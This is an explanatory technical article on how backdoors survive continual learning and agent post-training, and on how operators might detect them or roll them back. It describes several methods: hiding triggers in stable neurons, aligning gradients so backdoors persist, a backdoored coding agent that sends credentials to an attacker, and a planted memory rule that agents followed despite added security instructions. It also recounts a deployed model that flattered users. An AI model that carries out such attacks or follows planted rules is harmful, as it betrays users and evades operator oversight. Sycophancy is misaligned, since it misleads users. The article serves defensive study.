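Fine-tuning on new data can also erase things the operator wants to keep. A network that learns to recognise cats and dogs, and then trains only on cars and lorries, may lose much of its ability to tell cats from dogs. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Continual learning is the study of how to train a model on one task after another without causing this forgetting.

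One approach is replay, in which the system keeps some examples from earlier tasks, or trains a second model to generate similar ones, and mixes these into the training for each new task. If the stored examples include poisoned ones, replay will keep reinforcing the backdoor. Even clean stored examples can help the attacker, because they preserve the weights that the old task uses, and the backdoor may use the same ones.

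The other main approach, regularisation, penalises changes to weights that earlier tasks rely on. A well-known version, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), minimises:

loss = loss on the new task + c × sum over all weights of [importance × (new value − old value)²]

A weight's importance reflects how sensitive the old task's loss is to it, and c sets the strength of the penalty. If a new task pulls equally hard on two weights and one is 100 times as important as the other, the important one moves about a hundredth as far. The penalty limits changes to a weight that matters for recognising dogs, whether or not that weight also carries a backdoor.

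So both methods could preserve a backdoor, but they don't do so automatically. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2025) began by observing that ordinary backdoors fade even in systems designed to retain what they learned earlier. They planted three existing kinds of backdoor in the first of five tasks, each consisting of two CIFAR-10 classes. In one illustration, a system with generative replay stopped giving the attacker's label to a photograph of a dog containing the trigger at the second, third or fourth task, depending on the attack. With a regularisation method, the three attacks averaged success rates of 73% to 75% over the five tasks, but these averages include the early tasks, before most of the decline.

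### Hiding the backdoor in weights that stay put

Guo and colleagues then looked for parts of a network that change little as it learns later tasks. In a network that used replay, they compared the 200 neurons that mattered most for the first task with 200 chosen at random. Over four further tasks, the weights of the important neurons changed by 0.05 on average, and those of the random ones by 0.36. The tasks relied mostly on different neurons, with at most 6.4% overlap between any two.

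Their latent task backdoor exploits this. The attacker controls the training of one task and nothing afterwards. They rank the neurons by importance for that task, take roughly the top 2%, and concentrate the backdoor in 70% to 90% of those. While training, they minimise:

loss = backdoor loss + max(0, clean loss − tolerance)

The second term is zero as long as the clean loss stays below the tolerance, so the attacker can devote the rest of the training to the backdoor. When the attacker used random neurons instead of important ones, the backdoor loss jumped at the next task.

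In a second attack, the blind task backdoor, the attacker inserts malicious code into the software that computes the loss, perhaps through a public code repository, without ever seeing the data or accessing the training run. The code adds triggers and wrong labels during training. Because the same code runs for every task, it can plant the backdoor again each time. The backdoor's survival is therefore less surprising than that of the latent attack, which has to persist through later tasks without being planted again.

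Guo and colleagues tested the attacks on six continual learning algorithms, four based on regularisation and two on replay, with two network designs and three image datasets. With a fixed trigger, the latent attack's success rate ranged from 82% to about 95% across the 36 combinations. It averaged about 90% for both types of algorithm, even though the weights changed considerably more under replay. On the CIFAR-10 tasks with one regularisation method, the latent attack averaged 90% and the blind attack 92%.

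The latent attack also worked on text. Guo and colleagues added a baseball player's name to posts about ice hockey so that a language model would classify them as posts about baseball. The success rate averaged 93.4% over ten tasks and was still 85% after the last.

The loss of accuracy was sometimes obvious. On handwritten digits, the easiest dataset, the latent attack lowered the accuracy of five of the six algorithms from 99–100% to 91–93% with one of the networks. An operator who knew the usual accuracy would investigate a drop that large. The experiments also used sequences of only five or ten tasks, so they cannot show what happens after hundreds of updates.

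### Rehearsing against a learner that changes

An attacker who controls none of the training can still prepare for later updates by practising on a substitute. *Attack on Prompt* (Nguyen, Tran and Ho, 2025) does this against systems that keep a large pre-trained image model frozen and learn only a pool of small vectors called prompts. Most of these systems pick the few prompts that best match each image and feed them to the frozen model, which classifies the image.

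The attacker supplies the training images for one class. They cannot see the victim's model or change any labels, and they alter at most 25 images, which is 0.1% of the larger dataset. To design the trigger, they train their own prompt-based learner on public images. In each of five or ten rounds, they adjust the trigger for several steps, then train the learner on more data so that its prompts change. The finished trigger has therefore had to work on several versions of the learner.

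The table gives the average attack success rate after the last task for four of the six systems that Nguyen and colleagues attacked. All three columns use the same 200 classes, but each column to the right divides them into more, smaller tasks.

| Learning system | 5 tasks | 10 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2P | 99.76% | 99.56% | 98.24% |
| DualPrompt | 99.57% | 99.26% | 96.17% |
| HiDe-Prompt | 98.65% | 94.66% | 93.79% |
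| CODA-Prompt | 98.16% | 96.55% | 71.27% |

CODA-Prompt combines all of its prompts for every image, so clean prompts still influence the answer when the trigger is present. Narcissus, an older attack without the rehearsal, started strongly against L2P on a dataset of bird photographs but ended at about 14% after five tasks, while the new attack ended at 99.96%.

A trigger optimised this heavily might fool any model, as an adversarial example does. Nguyen and colleagues tested for this on untampered models. Triggers made with a more common loss function worked 34% to 97% of the time, whereas with their final method the models never ranked the attacker's label first. The survival figures therefore measure a planted rule. But these systems freeze almost the whole network, so a backdoor presumably survives much more easily in them than in a system that updates all its weights, as Cursor's Composer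 does.

### A backdoor that looks like something worth remembering

*BadGCL* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) takes the idea of hiding behind memory furthest. The attack targets graph neural networks, which classify items using the links between them, such as citations between research papers. The trigger is a small cluster of extra items attached to the item the attacker wants misclassified.

The attacker can do anything during the first task, including changing the loss and the weights, but has no knowledge of later tasks or access to them. The attacker first trains a clean model and records its gradient, then searches for a trigger whose gradient resembles the clean one and differs from gradients for other samples of the data. The search also includes a term that keeps the trigger's effect steady as it passes through the network's layers. The attacker then trains the backdoor into the model.

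The reason this should last is fairly simple. Write the backdoor loss as:

backdoor loss = clean loss on the first task + gap

The operator's protection against forgetting keeps the clean loss low. It also keeps the backdoor loss low if the attacker has made the gap between the two losses small and their gradients similar, because later updates then change the gap little. For example, if the operator holds the clean loss at 0.2 and the gap stays at 0.1, the backdoor loss is 0.3, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 74% for the attacker's label.

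The next table shows attack success rates against a victim that uses replay, after it has learned 35 tasks on a network of research papers. In the easier test, the victim is told which task an item belongs to and chooses between that task's two labels, while in the harder test it chooses among all 70 labels. P-Trojan is a 2026 attack by Cui and colleagues on language models under continual fine-tuning, and GTA is an older attack on graph networks that do not keep learning.

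| Attack on the first task | Choice of 2 labels | Choice of 70 labels |
|---|---|---|
| BadGCL | 99.46% | 98.74% |
| P-Trojan, adapted to graphs | 89.36% | 67.86% |
| Latent task backdoor, adapted to graphs | 83.15% | 2.98% |
| GTA | 49.82% | 3.05% |

GTA's 49.82% is about what guessing between two labels would give, so it is not evidence that the backdoor partly survived. In the harder test, GTA's backdoor has plainly gone. The latent task backdoor also collapses there, which suggests that some of its apparent persistence depends on how many labels the model can choose from. However, this comparison comes from researchers who developed a rival attack and had to adapt the latent attack to a kind of network it was not designed for. In Guo and colleagues' own tests, the latent attack still succeeded at least 85% of the time on a dataset with ten labels in every task.

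BadGCL barely affected clean accuracy, which was 92.54% in the easier test compared with 92.76% without poisoning. The attack still succeeded 97.91% of the time against a victim that used regularisation instead of replay. Without the gradient-matching term, the backdoor persisted only weakly. These results are the strongest evidence that protection against forgetting can preserve a backdoor, although they apply to an attacker who fully controlled the first stage of training.

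### Language models that become agents

Developers often build an agent by training somebody else's language model further, as Cursor did when it built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, tested whether a backdoor in the original model survives the further training. The attacker here is a supplier, not someone who breaks into a running service, but both cases raise the question of how later learning affects the backdoor.

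In one experiment, researchers planted a backdoor in three programming models with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights. When a certain comment appeared in the code an agent was working on, the agent issued a command that would send a file of credentials to the attacker. The researchers then trained each model on clean data, as a developer would, first with 3,000 updates of supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate records of successful work, and then with 150 steps of reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for fixing bugs.

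The backdoor worked in 100% of tests before this training. The table shows what remained after each stage. The attacker did extra preparation on the "refined" backdoors.

| Model size | Ordinary: after fine-tuning | Ordinary: after reinforcement learning | Refined: after fine-tuning | Refined: after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
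| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Fine-tuning caused nearly all of the backdoor's weakening. Reinforcement learning barely changed what remained, which agrees with two earlier studies that Zhan and colleagues cite. But reinforcement learning ran for far fewer steps, so the difference may partly be due to the amount of training. When the trigger appeared at the first possible point in the agent's work, one rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. Each rate comes from 100 tests, so the increase could be chance, and Zhan and colleagues say they have not established whether it is reproducible.

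Even 7% would be serious for a backdoor that steals credentials. Continuing to fine-tune the 7-billion-weight model on clean data past 3,000 updates lowered the rate further, but not to zero.

The refinement, called PersistBD, follows from the formula for the effect of a clean update. Before releasing the model, the attacker trains it a little more to strengthen the backdoor and align the backdoor's gradient with that of clean fine-tuning. The attacker knows what kind of work the developer will train the agent to do but doesn't have the developer's data, so they use similar public examples. P-Trojan seeks the same alignment through the trigger, which PersistBD leaves unchanged. According to Zhan and colleagues, P-Trojan searches for trigger words whose gradient aligns with that of ordinary tasks.

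The largest model solved 33.7% of a standard set of software problems before tampering, but only 6.7% after the attacker planted the ordinary backdoor. Later training did not restore its ability, and a developer could hardly miss such a drop. The results for the 7-billion-weight model are more relevant to a hidden attack, although its untampered version solved none of the problems, so this test could not show a loss of ability.

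### Coming back to renew it

Li and colleagues confirmed that a backdoor stays in place as long as the attacker keeps poisoning a large enough share of every update. Poisoning two or five updates instead of one usually made the backdoor last longer after the attacker stopped, but not for every attack and dataset. With the learning rate that climbed to 0.5, the backdoor still disappeared immediately.

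A backdoor can also be renewed without further action by the attacker. In one BadGCL experiment, the victim model was trained on its first task again as its 5th, 10th or 15th task, and the attack success rate rose each time. Li, Zhao and colleagues call these repeats benign, but they do not make clear whether the repeated data still contained the poisoned examples. If it did, the rise would be expected. An operator could cause the same rise by retraining on archived interactions that include poisoned ones.

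Most of the conditions are unfavourable for someone attacking a live service through its data. They plant the backdoor through an update, which gives it a weaker start than initial training would, and they cannot choose which weights hold it. The backdoor is most likely to last in a system that learns slowly from data much like last month's and replays old examples, provided that few new examples pair the trigger with the right answer. In other systems, they would probably have to plant it again soon. Li and colleagues' entire observation period covered 14 updates, which would take Composer just under three days at one update every five hours.

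## Can monitoring detect the change?

A backdoor that would fade within a few days can still do harm before then, so the operator needs to notice the change early. They can check the incoming data, each new checkpoint, the weights held in memory, and what the model or agent does. Each check covers some of the attacks described so far and misses others.

### What a hash can establish

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. Changing a single bit of the file changes the fingerprint, and with a good hash function nobody knows how to make a second file with the same fingerprint. An operator can hash an approved checkpoint, sign the result with a private key, and later check that the weights in use still match. This would expose Costales and colleagues' patch, Qi and colleagues' inserted detector, or a bit flipped by Rowhammer, provided the operator hashes the copy in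 memory, because all three leave the file on disk unchanged.

Hash checks can't detect a backdoor planted through poisoned feedback. The operator's own training process writes the backdoor into the weights, and the operator then approves the checkpoint and signs its hash, so every later check passes. Comparing the new checkpoint with the previous one doesn't help either, because ordinary updates also change the weights. The operator can only judge an approved update by examining its training data or the updated model's behaviour.

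### Filtering data before the model learns from it

Reading the data by hand works poorly when little of it is poisoned. Sun and colleagues' weakest attack on a code assistant poisoned nine of 85,082 examples. Someone who read 1,000 examples at random would have had about a 10% chance of seeing a poisoned one, and would then have had to recognise an ordinary-looking line of code as malicious.

Automatic filters can examine everything. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, compared four defences for a logistic regression model that learns from a stream. One rejects inputs whose numbers are too large overall. Another lets outsiders submit inputs but not label them. The other two use a small set of trusted data to find the centre of each class, then give every new example a score and reject those above a threshold:

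centroid score = distance from the example to the centre of its labelled class

Slab score = |(centre of class A − centre of class B) · (example − centre of its labelled class)|

Suppose class A is centred at (2, 0) and class B at (−2, 0). An example at (1, 5) labelled A has a centroid score of about 5.1 and a Slab score of 4. An example at (−2, 0) labelled A is almost certainly mislabelled, since it lies exactly at the centre of B. The centroid filter ranks it as less suspicious than the first example, because its centroid score is only 4, but its Slab score is 16. Slab measures distance only along the line between the classes, where a wrong label does the most damage.

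The size filter was always weak. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri proved that an attacker can get past it, and that each time the attacker wants to move the model ten times closer to their target, they need only a fixed number of extra examples. The Slab filter did best on all four of their datasets when a tenth of the stream was poisoned. But filters also discard honest data, and the lowest error rates mostly came from thresholds that kept 70% or 90% of the clean examples. The damage also depended on the learning task. Clean examples quickly undid the poisoning on a simple medical dataset with nine features, but on film reviews with 100 features, the attacker could cause more mistakes than the number of poisoned examples they sent.

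Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri left backdoors and neural networks to future work, but Slab's formula suggests it would have trouble with a rare trigger. If the trigger never appears in the trusted data, that feature is zero in both class centres and in the difference between them, so adding the trigger to an example doesn't change its Slab score. The filter could still detect a wrong label, but an attacker can avoid this by adding the trigger to examples that already belong to the target class. In a logistic model, these correctly labelled examples produce weaker updates, so the attacker needs more of them.

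An operator can also limit how many examples each account contributes to an update. If a backdoor needs 250 examples and the limit is five, the attacker needs 50 accounts. The protection this gives depends on how much an account costs to create. If the operator also records which account supplied each example, and when, they can look up everything else from the same account once they have found one poisoned example by other means.

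### Certificates against an attacker who adapts

Filters that stop known attacks may fail against new ones. A robustness certificate avoids this problem by proving a limit on the damage from any attack within stated rules. Most certificates assume that the attacker poisons a fixed dataset before training starts. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) present what they believe is the first general method for certifying robustness against an attacker who watches the model learn and adjusts the attack in response.

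In their setting, each new example comes from the attacker with a fixed probability, and from honest users otherwise. The attacker can see the model's whole history but must choose examples from an allowed set, for instance those below a certain size. The proof uses a bookkeeping function B, which assigns a number to every possible set of weights. Suppose the operator can find a B and a constant c such that, for all possible weights and every example the attacker may send:

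damage at the current weights + expected change in B after the next update ≤ c

Summed over T updates, the changes in B add up to the difference between its last and first values. If B stays within fixed limits, the total damage is therefore at most cT plus a remainder that does not grow with T. Dividing by T gives an average damage of at most c in the long run. This bound holds for any attack strategy, because the inequality holds whichever example the attacker picks at each step.

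The hard part is finding a B that gives a usefully small c. Bose and colleagues can find one efficiently for learners that estimate an average and for linear classifiers. They computed certificates for streams in which 1% to 5% of the examples came from the attacker, on tasks such as telling handwritten 1s from 7s. They also used the certificates to choose the learning rate and the strength of regularisation, because poor choices made the learner much easier to attack. The three kinds of attack they tried always did less damage than the certified limit.

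One experiment, on human feedback, used a reward model that predicted how helpful people would find an answer. Someone who wanted a language model to favour a political party, for example, could target such a model. *Certifying robustness against dynamic data poisoning*, a summary from ServiceNow, where some of the researchers work, presents protecting reward models as an important use of the method. The experiment supports a narrower claim, because its reward model was linear and used features from a fixed language model, whereas a commercial chatbot's reward model would normally be a large neural network. Bose and colleagues leave deep learning to future work.

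The certificates in these experiments also limit errors on ordinary inputs, which are not the kind of damage that concerns us here. Mathematically, the operator can measure damage on other inputs instead, including ones with a trigger, but would have to know the trigger first.

### Why ordinary tests miss a rare trigger

The operator can test each new checkpoint before release, as Cursor does with its evaluation suites. But if one input in 100,000 carries the trigger, 10,000 random test inputs have only about a 10% chance of including it. A 95% chance takes about 300,000 inputs. Even if the test does include a triggered input, a single failure makes no visible difference to the overall score. A backdoor that makes the model fail on one input in 100,000 lowers accuracy by 0.001 percentage points, while an accuracy of 95% measured on 10,000 inputs has a standard error of about 0.2 points.

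Many operators run the same tests on every checkpoint so that the scores are comparable. If the trigger is not in those tests, repeating them will never find it. An operator that drew 10,000 fresh inputs for each release would test 300,000 over 30 releases, which takes a little over six days at one release every five hours. This helps detect a backdoor that lasts for a week if its trigger is a common phrase, but not if the trigger is a secret string.

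### Letting participants check the shared model

The operator does not know the trigger but can look for side effects of planting the backdoor. *BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020) does this for federated learning, where the participants together hold more varied test data than the server, and the attacker cannot see most of that data.

In each round, the server sends the new shared model to ten randomly chosen participants, along with a series of recently accepted models. Each participant runs all of them on its own data and calculates how often each model misclassifies members of every class and how often it wrongly assigns other inputs to that class. These error rates normally change only slightly from one honest round to the next. A newly planted backdoor tends to raise the errors for one or two classes, even on inputs without the trigger. If the latest change is an outlier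 compared with previous ones, the participant votes to reject the model.

Some voters may be malicious and some honest ones may judge wrongly, so the number of votes needed to reject a model can't be too low or too high. Suppose two of the ten voters are malicious, and three quarters of the eight honest ones judge correctly. Up to four voters may then object to a clean model, two from malice and two by mistake, while six honest voters will object to a poisoned one. The server should therefore require five or six objections.

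Andreina and colleagues tested this against model replacement, which needs only one round. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor made the model classify cars in front of a striped background as birds, and none of the voters had such pictures. The table shows results when voters compared the new model with about 20 earlier ones and five objections were enough to reject it. The ranges cover three ways of dividing the data between the server and the participants.

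| Who checks the model | Poisoned updates missed | Clean updates wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 0% | 2.1% to 2.9% |
| Server alone | 0% | 11.4% to 19.3% |
| Participants and server | 0% | 2.9% to 4.3% |

Detection depended heavily on the number of earlier models in the history. With about ten on FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters, every configuration missed every attack. With about 30 on CIFAR-10, participants checking without the server missed up to 60% of attacks. An operator would have to find a good length by experiment, and a length that works for one dataset may not work for another.

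The defence was also tried against an attacker who knows about it and adjusts the poisoned update until it passes the same test on the attacker's own data. Depending on how the data was divided, participants missed 0% to 11% of these attacks and the server alone missed 0% to 33%. Together they missed none. These percentages are all multiples of one ninth, which suggests that each is based on very few attacks.

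The results on FEMNIST were better than those on CIFAR-10, with no errors of either kind when participants took part and the history was about 20 models long. But the FEMNIST attack made the model misclassify an entire class of characters, which is much easier to notice than a rare trigger. The method is also designed to detect a sudden change. An attacker who plants the backdoor gradually would cause smaller changes in each round, and each accepted model would become part of the standard for judging the next.

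### Checking weights in memory

Once a checkpoint is in service, the operator knows exactly what its weights should be, so any difference is a sign of tampering or a fault. A full hash can detect a difference, but it is computationally demanding because it has to read every weight, and a large model has billions.

Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021), in *RADAR*, reduce the cost by protecting mainly the highest bit of each 8-bit weight. They had studied an attack that flips bits to wreck an image classifier's accuracy, and it chose the highest bit in at least 91% of cases. RADAR divides the weights into groups, adds up each group to get a sum M, and stores two bits:

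first bit = whether M/256, rounded down, is odd

second bit = whether M/128, rounded down, is odd

If M is 300, the first bit is 1 and the second is 0. Flipping a weight's highest bit changes the weight by 128. If a flip turns a 5 into −123, M falls to 172, the two bits become 0 and 1, and the mismatch reveals the attack. Two flips in opposite directions would leave M unchanged, so RADAR forms its groups from weights that are far apart and reverses the sign of some of them according to a secret key. The attacker then can't tell which flips would cancel out.

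On average, RADAR detected 9.6 of 10 bit flips in ResNet-18, and in simulations it added 1.8% to the running time. The stored bits took up 5.6 kilobytes. A standard error-detecting code would have added almost 10% to the running time and needed 36.4 kilobytes. RADAR checks the weights each time the processor fetches them from main memory, so an attacker has no interval between checks to exploit.

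This check was not built to find backdoors, and it often misses flips in lower bits. For example, if a flip changes M from 300 to 316, both stored bits stay the same. An attacker who avoids the highest bits needs about 30 flips instead of ten to do similar damage to the smaller ResNet-20. Li, Rakin and colleagues suggest storing a third bit to protect the second-highest position as well.

RADAR would very probably detect at least some of the flips made by ROBBIN, the attack that uses whatever flips the chip produces, if they were spread evenly over the eight bits of a weight. ROBBIN needed 70 to 86 flips in an 8-bit model, and the chance that none of 70 evenly spread flips would hit the highest bit of a weight is about one in 11,000. An attacker who knew about RADAR could look for memory pages where the flips avoid those bits, but would have fewer pages to choose from.

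### A fixed question for a language model

*LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) uses the language model itself to detect changes. The operator runs a fixed text through the approved model and stores the numbers it produces just before choosing the next word. To check the model later, the operator runs the same text again and checks that the numbers match exactly. A changed weight usually alters a result somewhere in the network, and the later layers carry the difference through to the final numbers.

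Processing a longer text uses more of the weights in more ways, but takes longer. The table shows results for ten openly available models with 1 billion to 30 billion weights. The researchers flipped one random bit at a time, 500,000 times per model.

| Length of the fixed text | Single flips detected | Added running time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 8% to 48% | 0.3% to 0.7% |
| 10 tokens | 66% to 97% | 0.5% to 0.9% |
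| 40 tokens | 81% to 99.6% | 0.6% to 1.5% |
| 200 tokens | 91% to 99.8% | 1.0% to 7.7% |
| 1,000 tokens | 97% to 99.9% | 3.5% to 28.9% |

Tahmasivand and colleagues recommend 200 tokens and report a detection rate of more than 94%. This is an average across ten models, five of which were below 94%. The flips that LM-Fix missed were mostly in the least significant bits and had no meaningful effect on how well the model predicted text. LM-Fix also detected every variant they tried of two targeted attacks, which flip between 5 and 25 bits to disable a model's refusals. It would probably also detect a backdoor planted with several flips, because it compares exact numbers and does not need the trigger to be present, but they did not test one.

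The added times in the table are for a check after every answer, before the user receives it. The operator can save time by checking every few minutes instead, but an attack can then take effect between checks. Tahmasivand and colleagues consider longer intervals safe because Rowhammer is slow, and cite research in which a useful flip on a graphics card took about 30 hours per memory bank. But ROBBIN's attacker maps the vulnerable cells beforehand, and the final hammering can be much quicker than the search. An intruder with administrator rights, like the one Costales and colleagues describe, doesn't need Rowhammer. They could write a patch just after one check and restore the original weights just before the next, or replace the stored reference.

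In a live learning system, the operator has to compute a new reference for every approved update. If an update contains a backdoor, its reference will match the backdoored model.

The intermediate results that language model servers save are also worth checking. Servers save them for text that many requests share, such as a long set of instructions, to avoid computing them again. An operator who monitors only the weights may miss a change to these results that affects many users' answers. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) proposes hashing each saved block and checking the hash before reuse. The researchers knew of no earlier method for checking this data while a model is running.

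### Error-correcting memory and attestation

Error-correcting memory provides some protection in hardware by storing a few check bits with each block of data. The common type corrects one wrong bit per block and detects two, which would stop an attack that relies on a single flip. If three or more bits in the same block flip, it may miss the error or even flip a correct bit.

Rowhammer can defeat error correction on graphics cards as well as in ordinary memory. In *GPUHammer* (2025), bits flipped on an NVIDIA card cut models' accuracy by up to 80%. *GPUThor* (2026) reports the first Rowhammer attacks to defeat error correction on a graphics card, by activating different memory rows in an uneven pattern. The attacks used the flips to gain higher privileges on the machine, not to plant a backdoor, but someone with those privileges could plant one by overwriting a model's weights directly. Error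 correction still makes attacks harder, because the attacker needs several flips close together where one might otherwise have been enough.

Hardware attestation is meant for cases where an intruder has taken over the operating system and could fake the result of a software check. A protected chip hashes what the machine loads at start-up, signs the hash and sends it to someone who knows the correct value. The signed hash is good evidence of what the machine loaded, but it does not cover later changes. If an attacker flips a bit an hour after start-up, the report will still look correct until the hardware takes a new measurement.

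### Watching for triggered inputs

The operator can also watch the inputs and answers of a running system. This works whether the backdoor came from poisoned data or altered weights, but the operator has to recognise something unusual about a triggered input.

STRIP, an early detector for image classifiers, lays each incoming image over several unrelated pictures. An ordinary image's predicted label should vary with the other picture, whereas a strong trigger keeps producing the attacker's label. The method may fail if the overlay destroys the trigger, which seems likely for a faint pattern. A later detector, TeCo, applies different kinds of distortion, such as blur or noise, and records how severe each must be to change the label. These severities tend to be similar for a clean image. A triggered image might keep the attacker's label under a strong change in brightness but lose it after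 slight blurring, and TeCo flags that inconsistency.

*Test-Time Backdoor Defense via Detecting and Repairing* (Guan, Liang and He, 2023) found that TeCo depends heavily on the model's design. For each image in a batch, the paper's own detector temporarily removes the neurons that the image activates most strongly and counts how many predictions in the whole batch change. If the image contains the trigger, this tends to disable the backdoor, which also changes the predictions for other triggered images and raises the count.

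Each detector was used to find the neurons responsible for a backdoor, and those neurons were then permanently removed. The table shows averages over seven types of backdoor in CIFAR-10 classifiers, using one batch of 100 images.

| Model | Attack success before | After, with TeCo | After, with the neuron-based detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 88.2% | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| VGG-19 | 85.4% | 65.6% | 2.6% |

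These figures measure detection and removal together, so they don't give the detectors' error rates. With the new detector, clean accuracy fell by 2.6 percentage points on ResNet-18 and 2.3 on VGG-19.

A more basic limit is that monitoring can't detect a trigger until the attacker uses it. When only 1% of images contained the trigger, Guan and colleagues pooled 20 batches to find enough of them. Pooling suits a traffic camera that records the same sticker every day, but an attacker who types a secret phrase once, to get one piece of malicious code, may never give the defender enough examples.

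### Searching for an unknown trigger

The operator can search for the trigger instead of waiting for the attacker to use it. In an image classifier, this means computing, for each label, a small pattern that pushes nearly any image towards that label. If an unusually small pattern is enough for one label, it may be a backdoor trigger. The search is feasible because the number of labels is limited and pixel values can be changed gradually.

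Triggers are harder to find in language models. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion strings of three tokens. Gradients can guide the search, so the operator doesn't have to try them all but still has to decide what output to look for. This output is easy to define if it is gibberish, but hard if it is an occasional security flaw in otherwise good code. In GREAT, the trigger is an angry tone, so there is no single string to find.

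Customers who reach a model only through a provider's interface can't inspect its weights or internal results, but they can ask it the same questions every day and watch for different answers. This may reveal that the provider has replaced the model, but a system that learns while running often changes for legitimate reasons, and a backdoor hardly affects answers to questions without the trigger. Tahmasivand and colleagues suggest adding similar checks to LM-Fix, including tasks with known answers and tests of whether rewording a question changes the reply, but they have not tested these yet.

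### Tracing where an agent's memories came from

Someone who reads a planted memory may mistake it for a sensible company rule, so several defences check each memory's source as well as its content.

*MemLineage* (2026) describes a system that signs every entry and records it in a log that nobody can alter unnoticed. It also keeps a graph of which entries the agent derived from which others. Suppose an agent reads a malicious web page, saves a summary of it, and a week later writes a new procedure based on the summary. Even if the procedure contains none of the page's wording, the graph connects the two. If the agent then tries to send an email because of that procedure, the system can block the action because the procedure derives from an untrusted source. This should help with what Yang and colleagues call propagation, where a malicious rule leads to further records when the agent acts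 on it.

In six attack cases, the attack succeeded every time without a defence and never with *MemLineage*. Each check took less than a millisecond. However, the main experiment used scripted behaviour instead of calling a real language model. It shows that the system enforces its rule when it has a correct graph of which memories influenced new ones. In practice, the system must estimate those influences, and its estimates may be wrong.

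Signatures have a limit similar to that of hashes. A signature proves who wrote an entry and that nobody has changed it since, but an agent that accepts a false note as true will store and sign a false memory. MINJA's attacker is an ordinary user, so to block the attack, the operator would have to treat other users' questions as untrusted. The agent could then make less use of the shared experience that the memory is meant to provide.

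Another approach gives every memory a trust score. Sunil and colleagues designed a score based on whether the stored code is safe, whether it runs correctly in an isolated environment and whether the text contains suspicious patterns. The agent retrieves only memories that score above a threshold. They found this threshold hard to set, because a strict one could reject every entry while a looser one let subtle attacks through. The score also declines with age, which may remove old but accurate records along with poisoned ones. They also mention A-MemGuard, a defence that controls access to memory and verifies its integrity, but note that it needs direct access to the memory system, which customers of a closed service don't have.

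### Six defences against one planted rule

Leong also compared six defences against the planted email-forwarding rule, using 5,040 runs across nine openly available models. All nine stored the rule every time, so the results measure only whether a defence stopped them from acting on it later.

Two of the defences examined only the user's message, so they could not catch poison that arrived in a document the agent retrieved for itself. Two more examined retrieved documents but failed to flag the fake compliance notice. One of these was a classifier built from 60 examples. It had scored 100% on the 12 examples held back for testing, but that test was too small to show that it was reliable. The other was a small language model. Three of the most capable commercial models did flag the same document when Leong gave it to them, so using a more capable model to check retrieved documents can help,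 presumably at a higher cost per document.

The fifth defence added security rules to the agent's instructions, such as a ban on sending email to any address the user had not supplied in the current session. The attack still succeeded in 77.8% of runs because seven of the nine models followed the stored rule anyway.

Only the sixth defence worked. It removed the tool that the agent uses to read its saved memories, and the attack's success rate fell to zero for eight of the nine models. Leong did not get the same result for the ninth after restarting the system and repeating the test. The defence severely limits the agent, which can still list the names of its memories but can no longer read any of them, including the useful ones. It also leaves the malicious document in the company's files. In a separate test on hosted models, three found the document there again and followed it, and the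 attack succeeded in 32.5% to 97.5% of runs.

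## Can the system be rolled back to a clean state?

Blocking an agent's access to its memories, as Leong did, stops a planted rule from working but leaves the rule in storage. To remove the rule and keep the system useful, an operator can try to restore the system to its state before the attack. This requires a saved copy of that state, an estimate of when the attack began, and a way to stop the attacker from repeating it.

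How hard it is to roll back the system depends on how the attacker planted the backdoor. If someone altered the weights in memory, the operator still has a correct copy on disk and can reload it. If the model learned the backdoor from data, clean and poisoned examples have shaped the same weights, so going back to an older checkpoint removes the effects of both.

### How far back to go

Suppose an operator releases a checkpoint every five hours and finds a backdoor three days after the attack began. By then the operator has released about 14 checkpoints, any of which may contain the backdoor. Rolling back to the last checkpoint from before the attack also discards three days of learning from honest users.

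The operator rarely knows exactly when the attack began. If it began between three and seven days ago, a safe rollback has to undo all seven days, or about 33 checkpoints, even though up to four days of that learning may have been clean.

An operator who knows the trigger can test every saved checkpoint with it, but the attack started before the oldest checkpoint that produces the payload. Margiotta and colleagues found that a model can move most of the way towards an attacker's goal before its answers change. A checkpoint that passes the test may need only a little more poisoned data to fail it, so the operator should go back further, ideally to a checkpoint saved before the first poisoned example arrived.

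Keeping old checkpoints is fairly cheap. A model with 100 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 200 gigabytes, so a month of checkpoints saved every five hours would need about 29 terabytes. Recovering the lost learning is harder. The operator could train the old checkpoint on the clean part of the last three days' data, but a loop like Cursor's needs feedback on suggestions made by the model it is updating, and later versions made the suggestions in that data. If any poisoned data remains in the archive, retraining on it could plant the backdoor again.

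OpenAI rolled back a model in April 2025, although nobody had attacked it. On Friday 25 April, the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, which then ran ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and was too quick to endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the problem was clear by Sunday. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the harm, then began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

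The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with some users, though a few expert testers had felt something was slightly off. One of its changes was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

This rollback was easy because ordinary users could see the fault, OpenAI knew which release had caused it, and the previous version was still available. Even so, about four days passed between the full release and the full restoration. A system updated every five hours would go through 19 releases in that time. A backdoor with a secret trigger would produce few complaints, and the operator might not know which release introduced it.

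### Weights changed in memory

Reloading trusted weights undoes bit flips and patches. It costs no learning, because the operator returns to the current checkpoint, not an older one.

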